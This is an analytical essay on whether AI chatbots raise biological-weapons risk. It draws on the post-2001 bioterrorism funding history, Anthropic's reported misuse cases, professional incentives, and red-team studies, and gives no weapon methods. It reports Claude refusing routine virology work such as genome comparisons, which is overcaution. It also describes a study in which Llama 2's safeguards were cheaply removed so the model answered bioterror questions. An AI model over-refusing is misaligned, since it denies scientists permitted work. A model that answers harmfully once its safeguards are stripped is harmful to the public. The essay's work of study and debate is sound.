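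At Righetti's rate, saving about 9,500 lives would have covered the whole $78.8 billion. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, so the programmes would have covered their cost if they had prevented even 1% as many deaths. They may well have done so, but that would not show that bioterrorism spending was the best way to prepare. Leitenberg argued in 2005 that a government can get such side benefits for a fraction of the price by funding them directly.

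Some of the most widely useful improvements also faded. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public-health laboratories, describes a "brief surge" of spending after 2001, when many state and local laboratories bought equipment and hired staff. By the 2014 budget request, federal money for state and local preparedness was 30% below its 2002 level, and money for hospital preparedness was 46% below its 2006 level. BioWatch's budget, meanwhile, rose from $85 million in 2007 to $115 million in 2013.

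*Avoiding the Plague*, from the defence think tank CSBA, may give a fair verdict on the early years. It found that a broad effort made sense but that a lot of waste had come with the rapid growth in funding.

### What people learned from it

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies this history to AI. She argues that exaggerating threats leads to costly and ineffective programmes, and cites several projects from after September 11 as examples.

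Other specialists probably learned a similar lesson at work, though this is a guess based on their ages. A biologist who won one of the new grants at 30 in 2003 is now 53 and has heard predictions of an imminent attack for most of her career. A 28-year-old who tests AI models was three when the anthrax letters arrived, and may know about BioWatch only from reading, if at all.

Not everyone who lived through the episode became a sceptic. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, stress that leaders of both parties supported the programmes for 16 years. The people who built them may have learned mainly how long preparation takes. Richard Danzig is harder to classify. Leitenberg criticised him for overstating how easily terrorists could cause mass casualties, but Danzig later led the study of Aum Shinrikyo that provides much of the sceptics'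 evidence.

Experience can also mislead. Someone who remembers one false alarm may dismiss the next too quickly, especially if it sounds the same.

### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Warnings about AI and biological weapons sound like the earlier warnings about bioterrorism. Before 2001, according to Leitenberg, the usual slogan was "It's not a matter of whether; just when." In both periods, people have described what an attacker could do with a finished weapon but said little about how he would get one. Warnings about AI could also have the effect that Leitenberg blamed on American officials, because when a company announces that its model might help a novice build a weapon, novices can hear the announcement too.

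But the evidence about AI is different. In 2001, the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters left no doubt that some people were willing to kill. The main unknown was whether terrorists could make an effective biological weapon, and few people tried to find out. The foreword to Leitenberg's study says the government set aside almost $30 billion within four years "in the absence of virtually any threat analysis". With AI, researchers have measured part of what attackers would need, and they published Active Site's trial even though it gave little support to those who are worried. They know much less about who would want to use AI for an attack.

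GAO's criticism of BioWatch still applies to some of this testing. Evaluators will have trouble interpreting a result if they haven't said in advance which results would show that a model is dangerous or safe. Anthropic's safeguards, like BioWatch, respond to a danger that tests cannot yet clearly confirm or rule out.

The technology also changes faster now, so a judgement about a chatbot may be out of date within months, whereas one about al-Qaeda's laboratory skills could stay roughly right for years. Leitenberg limited his assessment to the near future and left genetic engineering by terrorists to later decades. He may have been right about 2005, but that does not establish what an attacker could do in 2026.

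The remedies also differ, because filters on an AI model restrict access and are easy to remove, while the laboratories built after 2001 gave more people access to dangerous organisms. Closing a laboratory doesn't take away what its staff have learned. The current proposal most like the laboratories is to create the large virus datasets that vaccine designers want, because nobody could take the data back after a leak.

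## What do the professions involved stand to gain or lose?

The spending after 2001 gave many people a financial interest in how seriously the public took biological weapons. AI has given more professions the same kind of interest, and critics often cite that interest to dismiss what those professions say. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of suspected misuse of Claude, and reactions divided roughly by profession.

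### The five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes scientists who hid their location to use Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. They were working on viruses or toxins:

| Subject | Aim of the research | What Anthropic's filters did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Find changes that help it spread or escape the immune system | Blocked the request for help with a grant application |
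| Bird flu | Learn how the virus adapts to mammals | Limited the researcher to older, weaker models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Learn how they disable immune defences, partly by weakening one | Let Claude draft a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | Find painkillers and other drugs | Let most of the work through |
| Other toxins | Mostly to develop treatments, within a national research programme | Let most of the work through |

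Only the first two projects involved making a virus more dangerous. Anthropic found the chikungunya project suspicious partly because civilian researchers planned to do the work at a military institute. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic judged Claude's help to be mostly clerical. In the last case, the researcher asked Claude to keep the identity of some toxins vague in progress reports.

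Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, did not name the countries or institutions, and did not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* overstates what the report describes, because the filters let most of the work through in three of the five cases. Anthropic banned the accounts afterwards, but in the chikungunya case the operator was back within days.

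### Who saw a warning

Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security research group, reviewed the report before its release. He told The New York Times that the findings were "chilling examples". Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, gave a public-health physician's view. She was "very, very worried", and pointed out that Anthropic had acted voluntarily because no law required it to. (The remark that Wain-Hobson attributes to Kevin Esvelt has much the same wording, so it may really be hers.)

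The journal *Science* then asked a range of experts for their opinions. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against risky virus research, thought the resulting article showed a split between professions. In his reading, academics tended to play down the danger, while people from security and public health tended to see it. One of the latter warned that there would not be five more warnings before something bad happened.

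Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, argued that many and perhaps all of the experiments were basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek account of the same article. Researchers often study mutations that already exist in nature to learn how a virus causes disease, which does not mean they are designing a worse one.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said it was "not possible to determine" what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know the researchers' publication records, their institutions' affiliations, who paid for the work, and whether the country had an active programme. Anthropic withheld most of this, partly because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm.

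Wain-Hobson complains that nobody in the article mentioned the concealment, which he thinks honest scientists would not need. But according to Dnews, Koblentz did discuss it, saying that a scientist in a country without access to Claude might well disguise their location to get a useful tool, and that military institutes in many countries pay for research on infectious disease.

Koblentz seems right about location. Anyone who uses Claude from a blocked country has to hide where they are, whether they study vaccines or weapons, so a hidden location doesn't help tell them apart. The vague progress reports are more suspicious, since a person doesn't need them to get access, but scientists have other reasons for secrecy, such as protecting unpublished work.

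Anthropic argues that sophisticated weapons programmes make their work look harmless, and that even the scientists may not know its purpose. Thousands of people in the Soviet programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research. This is a fair historical point, but it makes suspicion hard to remove, because a project that looks innocent could be a well-disguised weapons project.

The split between professions has several exceptions. Wain-Hobson, a virologist, was alarmed. Koblentz and Filippa Lentzos, who both study biological weapons at universities, want governments to regulate who can use powerful models for biological research. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University works on health security and has advised Anthropic, but warned that people may be overestimating how useful today's models are for misuse. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur, saw nothing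 in the five cases that scientists could not have done without AI, but thought AI put the methods within reach of more people.

### Life scientists

Virologists could lose permission or money for some of their research if the public comes to see it as a threat. Wain-Hobson says that US rules already bar federal money for experiments like the chikungunya ones, and that the American Society for Microbiology still supports this type of research.

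They may also lose the use of AI tools. Andersen told *Science* that Claude can refuse even to compare the genomes of two Ebola strains, a normal task for a virologist. Forkast reports that Anthropic changed the filters on Claude Fable 5 in August 2026 so that they diverted about 85% fewer harmless biology questions to a weaker model. Questions about virology, toxicology and drug design still went to the weaker model, and Forkast concluded that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

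Some biologists fear that the warnings will lead to much wider restrictions. The pseudonymous essay *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, by Cremieux, argues that a vivid scenario is no substitute for data. It adds that American rules would delay access to the most advanced abilities by less than a year, because China has capable models too. Biologists have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anybody can check the claim about Chinese models.

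Other life scientists gain from good relations with AI companies. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, two large research organisations, to develop Claude for scientific work. Scientists at such organisations have reason to want capable models with few restrictions, and perhaps also to avoid criticising the supplier.

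Some life scientists support restrictions, though. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers endorsed a plan to protect certain data on infectious diseases as hospitals protect sensitive health records. They wanted to stop anyone from training a model on the data to design deadly viruses. Scientists who expect to keep their own access may sacrifice little, but the plan would still mean more paperwork for them, and they did not have to endorse it.

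Virologists also have professional pride at stake. One who spent ten years learning her trade may not want to believe that a beginner with a chatbot could learn it in a summer. But pride doesn't seem to have distorted the judgement of the virologists whom Parry and colleagues surveyed, since it should have made them underestimate the novices in Active Site's trial, and they greatly overestimated how many would succeed.

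### People who work on biodefence

Agencies, contractors and start-ups that work on biodefence gain customers and budgets when governments recognise a threat, as they did after 2001. A start-up that sells software that recognises engineered pathogens, for instance, does better if people expect such pathogens.

Fear of blame also gives officials a reason to err on the side of warning. An official who dismisses a threat will probably lose her career if an attack follows, but if she warns of an attack that doesn't happen, the warning is soon forgotten or she can say that it worked. An official who weighed only the evidence might therefore reach a lower estimate of the risk than one who also thought about the inquiry that would follow an attack.

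Bettelheim and Owens report a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national-security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Seventy percent thought AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. These experts earn their living by working on threats, but they also know more about threats than most people, and the figure can't show which explains their answer. The figure also combines those who think AI raises the risk now with those who only expect it to.

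Not everyone in public health gains from this threat. Planners who prepare for flu or tuberculosis may see AI as competing for the same money. Leitenberg made that complaint about bioterrorism in 2005. But Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for national-security risks.

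### AI developers

A company that warns about its own product can look both powerful and responsible. If a model might help someone to make a weapon, customers may infer that it can do almost anything in biology, and regulators may trust a firm that volunteers bad news. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, accuses Anthropic of having used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She thinks it has paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to the harm that chatbots do already. (Her institute is known for its work on those present harms, so it too would gain if attention shifted.)

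Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, rejected the marketing explanation when he resigned in September. In a post that Wain-Hobson quotes, Coxon wrote that the fear was real, and that many executives sound calmer in public than in private. He was writing about the danger of AI in general, not biology. His account is good evidence that people at these companies are sincere, but they can still be wrong, and working among others who share a mistaken belief may make the mistake harder to notice.

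The filters are better evidence of developers' sincerity than the warnings are, because they cost developers business in biology, a market these companies want. R&D World reports that in April 2026 Anthropic paid about $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, an eight-person start-up building AI tools for drug development, and that OpenAI has built a model specially for biological reasoning. Anthropic kept the drug designers off its best model, at least for a time, whereas a company that cared only about its image would have published the warnings and given them access.

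But developers can also turn safeguards into an advantage. Anthropic concludes from the five cases that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities. That may well be right, and Koblentz and Lentzos want governments to do something similar. Restricting access in this way would also benefit a large company that can afford to vet laboratories, and hurt a small rival or a group that publishes its models for anyone to download.

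It would also give developers a good deal of power over science. David Gillum of Arizona State University asked in *Science* how far private technology companies should decide which research AI may assist. Philipp Hennig, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Tübingen, told the German Science Media Center that the companies' secrecy about their internal findings irritated him. He thinks that if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is truly worried, he could do more concrete things than call for global coordination.

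### AI-safety groups and their funders

Many AI-safety organisations are charities that depend on a few philanthropic funders, some of whom also support biosecurity. The best-known shared funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It funds both fields partly because its staff think that advanced AI and engineered pandemics are among the most serious dangers people face.

When a biosecurity group and an AI-safety group issue the same warning, their agreement is weaker evidence if one funder chose both because it already held that view. The same would be true of two sceptical groups with a common sponsor.

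Olvera says the people who understand the risk best mostly work in laboratories, government agencies or national security and don't write about it in public. Advocacy and policy organisations do so instead, she says, and their incentives push them to emphasise worst cases. She thinks this is a big reason the public debate makes AI-enabled weapons seem closer than practitioners think they are.

The mechanism is plausible. A charity that reported each year that its problem was smaller than people feared would probably struggle to raise money, and journalists seldom seek comment on unlikely disasters. But Olvera gives no data for the claim, and there are also incentives not to exaggerate. A group that does so may lose the trust of the officials it wants to influence. Writers can also attract readers by arguing that a popular fear is overblown, and Olvera works for a policy organisation, the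 Golden Gate Institute for AI.

In a prominent trial, Active Site found no clear benefit to novices from AI. A worried funder might have hoped for a different result, but a board that included representatives of two of the trial's funders approved publication. This doesn't prove that unwelcome results are never shelved, because outsiders wouldn't hear about those that were.

Funders may influence which questions researchers ask more than which answers they find. A funder who worries about novices using chatbots will pay for trials with novices. Even if every one of those trials were honest, the public would still know very little about skilled teams.

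### Telling bias from honest disagreement

Someone with a stake in a claim has a reason to make it whether or not it is true, so the stake can't show that the claim is false. Gammack, the DNA-company executive, would profit from compulsory screening, but that doesn't change how much his competitors save by skipping the checks.

Interests matter more when nobody else can check the evidence. Hong and colleagues published their numbers, so a sceptic can recalculate the result of Active Site's trial regardless of who paid for it. The five cases rest on conversations that the public cannot read. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that the media repeat unverifiable claims from Anthropic without questioning them. One anonymous user carries little authority, but readers do have to decide how far to trust Anthropic. Weber's review helps a little, though the company presumably chose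 who would see the report in advance.

To show that money had biased people's opinions, a researcher would first have to rule out their training. Suppose she asks 200 people whether the risk from AI is high. Half of them work for groups with a worried funder and half don't. These invented numbers assume that the money has no effect at all:

| Training | Share who call the risk high | People with the funder | People without |
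|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 60% | 80 | 20 |
| Biology | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| People who call the risk high | | 52 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

The funded group looks nearly twice as worried, but only because more of its members trained in AI safety. If money mattered, funded people would be more worried than unfunded people with the same training, but they aren't.

Even that would not be enough, because funders choose people who already agree with them. The researcher would need to collect people's estimates before they apply for a grant and again a year or two later, then compare those who got the money with those who narrowly missed it. If the two groups started out alike and only the funded group became more worried, the likely cause would be the money, or at least the job and colleagues that came with it.

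The surveys that come closest to testing whether professional interests bias opinion sort experts by profession or training, as Boddie and colleagues did in 2015 and Parry and colleagues did more recently. They found differences between the groups, but these could come from what people learned, who chose them or who pays them. For now, it is reasonable to suspect that funding has biased opinion about AI and biological weapons, or that virologists play down the risk to protect their research, but these surveys cannot confirm either suspicion.

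Parry and colleagues' survey, which recorded people's estimates of the risk before and after they learned the trial's results, could provide an easier test. If interests distort judgement, people whose funding depends on the threat should have lowered their estimates less than others with the same training. Checking this would only require asking the respondents who pays them.

The small number of specialists would limit either test. A researcher would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share who call the risk high. Parry and colleagues had fewer than that in their whole survey.

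## Where have the two groups come to agree since 2023?

Nobody has asked the same specialists about AI and biological weapons every year since 2023, so we mostly have to judge whether opinion has shifted by comparing what people published at different times. Two studies from 2023 are a good place to start. Kevin Esvelt was the senior author of both, and most of his co-authors worked at MIT or SecureBio.

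### The 2023 dispute

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a one-hour exercise in an MIT class. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training asked GPT-4 and other chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and outlined how scientists obtain such viruses. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified viruses capable of causing a pandemic, LLMs would make them accessible to many people, including some with almost no laboratory training.

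That conclusion was strong for a one-hour classroom exercise. Soice and colleagues acknowledged in their methods section that the exercise was qualitative and not a rigorous experiment. They also accepted that chatbots could not yet show a non-expert how to reliably cause a pandemic. No group tried the task with only a search engine, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots added.

Four months later, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run or alter it. Seventeen people pretended to be bioterrorists and spent one to three hours questioning two versions of Meta's Llama 2 about a historical flu virus. The ordinary version usually refused to help, but the other, from which a developer had removed the safeguards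 for about $200, nearly always tried to answer. No participant found all the information they needed, though one came very close. Gopal and colleagues predicted that future models with published weights would give people enough help to acquire pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards were.

This study compared a model with safeguards to one without. It showed that people could cheaply remove safeguards, but it did not show that either version taught more than the internet would. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that LLMs matter because they make it quicker to judge whether an idea is feasible, and that people are more likely to act on an idea that looks feasible. That is plausible, but the study did not measure whether anyone became more willing to act.

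The best-known criticism came from 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI-safety researchers. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn checked the citations on biological risk in a policy paper that 1a3orn read as arguing for a ban on powerful open models. The best citations were statements by Anthropic based on data nobody outside the company could see. The rest led back to the MIT class, a single experiment without a control group. Critics also objected that neither study showed that a lack of information, rather than a lack of skill or materials, stopped attackers.

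*Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed that policy papers were overconfident and asked for better-designed experiments. One of Gopal's co-authors replied to the critics that the study could not show that current open models significantly raised the risk, because it had no comparison with Google, but still defended the prediction about future models.

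The dispute did not follow professional lines. Esvelt is a biologist, and his critics were writing on forums where many AI-safety researchers also write.

The prediction about future models has partly come true. By April 2025 DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download and run on a suitable computer, had outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. But very few of the novices in Active Site's trial finished the core laboratory tasks, even with unfiltered models, and nobody has shown that expert-level answers are enough for a novice to acquire a pandemic agent.

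### Better experiments, narrower claims

Since 2023 AI-safety researchers have changed their methods more than their conclusions. The critics were partly responsible for this, but a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post says that RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific were already writing up a study comparing teams that had LLMs and the internet with teams that had only the internet.

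The change is clearest at SecureBio because many of the same people worked on both the earlier and later research. In 2023 its staff helped write both disputed papers. By 2026 they had worked on a controlled comparison of novices with and without LLMs, and had reviewed the notebooks from Active Site's trial to find out why AI had not helped more. Lennart Justen, one of Gopal's co-authors, later ran the repeated tests of 27 models.

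The claims have also become narrower. Soice and colleagues had inferred access to a virus directly from a chatbot's answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that LLMs can widen the pool of people able to use biological expertise, but they limit that conclusion to tasks done on a computer. They are still worried, and report that the models' safeguards did not meaningfully hinder the novices in their study.

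More people now also ask whom AI helps. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) had already separated the risks of chatbots from those of biological design tools, and left open whether chatbots taught people better than search engines. The second International AI Safety Report, published in 2026, leaves open whether novices or skilled actors gain more from AI. Most sceptics could accept that wording, but few would have accepted the conclusion of the MIT exercise.

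The distinction between novices and skilled users may not stay this clear. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange predicts that people will soon put biology questions to AI agents, which will run the specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language. If he is right, novices will be able to use tools that now mostly help experts.

### What biosecurity specialists now say

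Many biosecurity specialists now accept that AI can help people who already have training. Filippa Lentzos, who complained in 2024 about exaggerated headlines, said in 2026 that AI strengthens existing expertise. She may not have changed her mind, since AI could help experts even if the headlines exaggerate what it does for everyone else.

In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 50 experts from universities, companies and government. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that they broadly agreed that AI was changing biological risk, but not on how much. Several thought LLMs made biological knowledge easier for more people to use. Others were more concerned that design tools could extend what skilled people can do. A third view was that tacit knowledge, poor data and the variability of experiments made it hard to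 say how quickly either would matter. The report describes many of the most serious routes to harm as speculative.

The papers that participants received beforehand are perhaps better evidence of convergence. Hamza Chaudhry wrote one of them for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. He called AI's help with biological attacks "currently marginal", though he expected that to change, and said most non-state attempts had failed because pathogens are difficult to acquire, grow and weaponise. A historian of weapons programmes could have made much the same argument. Peppin and colleagues had complained that the two literatures seldom cited each other, but in another of the papers Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists cited their sceptical review alongside Anthropic's announcement of stricter safeguards.

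Some biosecurity organisations have also started working on how to test AI models. In August 2025 the *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, advised the US government's AI testing centre to start with the worst biological outcomes, work out which AI abilities could lead to them, and design tests for those abilities. It warned against tests that lacked rigour or dealt with minor risks. Elsewhere the Johns Hopkins centre says that rules on AI should, at a minimum, cover new or altered agents that could start pandemics in people, animals or plants. But it has worked on catastrophic outbreaks for years, so it probably didn't start out as a sceptic.

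### Agreeing on what to do

Both groups want stronger checks on DNA orders, but this agreement is older than the dispute about chatbots. Soice and colleagues called for universal screening in 2023 and noted that its importance had been well known since 2006. Government policy has changed more. The White House issued a framework for screening in April 2024, and that October the US National Institutes of Health announced related rules for the researchers it funds.

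People can support screening without agreeing about AI, because screening also works against attackers who never use a chatbot. The less worried of the two imaginary analysts expects 25 deaths a year from deliberate epidemics even without AI. Suppose screening costs $50 million a year and would prevent half of those deaths. At Righetti's rate of $100 billion for 12,000 deaths, the benefit is about $104 million a year. Even if she thinks AI adds nothing to the danger, she should therefore support screening, though she would see no benefit in a filter that stops only attackers who rely on AI.

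The same is true of Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced on 24 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as an independent non-profit that will work with the national agencies for human health, animal health and defence science. Hindustan Times says that one of the lab's two objectives is to make sure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government's page mentions prevention, but it lists the first tasks as detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Both would be useful in a natural pandemic, so someone sceptical about AI-enabled weapons could willingly work there.

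The companies are providing their share of the funding as products and services. OpenAI will give the lab £100 million in computing power and credits for using its models, as well as access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide credits, access and technical support worth up to £100 million. These contributions may be valuable to the lab, but credits probably cost a company less than their face value, and they tie some of the research to the companies' own products.

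### Have people changed their minds?

A profession's average opinion can change even if none of its members change theirs. Suppose that in 2023, 20 out of 100 biosecurity specialists thought AI was a serious danger. By 2026, all 100 hold the same views as before, but 60 newcomers have joined them, 48 of whom are worried. The share who are worried has risen from 20% to 42.5%.

Newcomers have arrived, and people also move between the institutions involved. This movement makes agreement between the two groups less surprising. Calvin Zhang, who led the study of novices while at Scale AI, joined OpenAI in June 2026. Matt Clifford, who used to be the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, now leads Anthropic's international affairs, and *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes him praising the British lab.

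Only a survey that returns to the same people can distinguish those who changed their minds from those who recently joined the debate. The closest is the survey by Parry and colleagues, in which more than half of the participants revised their estimates after Active Site's trial and the range of estimates narrowed. This is one of the few measured signs of convergence. It shows that evidence can change minds, but the survey had no separate category for AI-safety researchers, so it doesn't show that the two groups have moved closer together.

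Shared funding makes some of the agreement less impressive. The Future of Life Institute paid for the Federation of American Scientists' meeting, helped organise it and supplied one of the background papers. The people invited presumably already thought the subject deserved a day of discussion.

In 2023 critics went further and suggested that Open Philanthropy, which had funded Gopal and colleagues' study, was either supervising research badly or deliberately buying propaganda. Somebody pointed out in response that Open Philanthropy had also funded research arguing that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk. That counts against the idea that it was paying for one conclusion, but not against the complaint that the experiments were weak.

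The most convincing signs of convergence are statements that didn't help the speaker's own case. Gopal's co-author conceded a weakness in the team's own study, and Chaudhry, whose employer warns about AI, called the technology's present effect marginal. Even the most sceptical biosecurity specialists whom Olvera interviewed expected automated laboratories to eventually make hands-on skill less of a barrier. Each side has shifted mainly on the subject the other knows best. AI-safety researchers have become more careful in their claims about what happens in a laboratory today, and biosecurity specialists are less sure that the barriers will last.

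### Where they still differ

Several disagreements from 2023 remain, and better AI has made some of them more pressing:

- **Novices.** Many AI-safety researchers expect that models will soon be able to coach a beginner through most of the work. Many biosecurity specialists expect practical skill to remain a serious obstacle for years.
- **Published models.** Gopal and colleagues wanted developers who publish a model's weights, or fail to protect them, to be liable for any catastrophe above a set size, and to carry insurance against it. Supporters of open models reply that this would sacrifice large benefits to prevent a harm that nobody has demonstrated.
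- **Safeguards.** Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals do. Wrong advice did hold back the novices in Active Site's trial. But a biologist with an honest question could no longer trust the answer, and might not find out until an experiment had failed.
- **Proof.** People still disagree about whether companies and governments should act before anyone has demonstrated that AI gives attackers serious help.
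- **Motive.** Neither group has produced much new evidence on how many people would use such a weapon. A sceptic who relies on the rarity of attackers has had little reason to change her mind since 2023, and neither has someone who fears the few exceptions.
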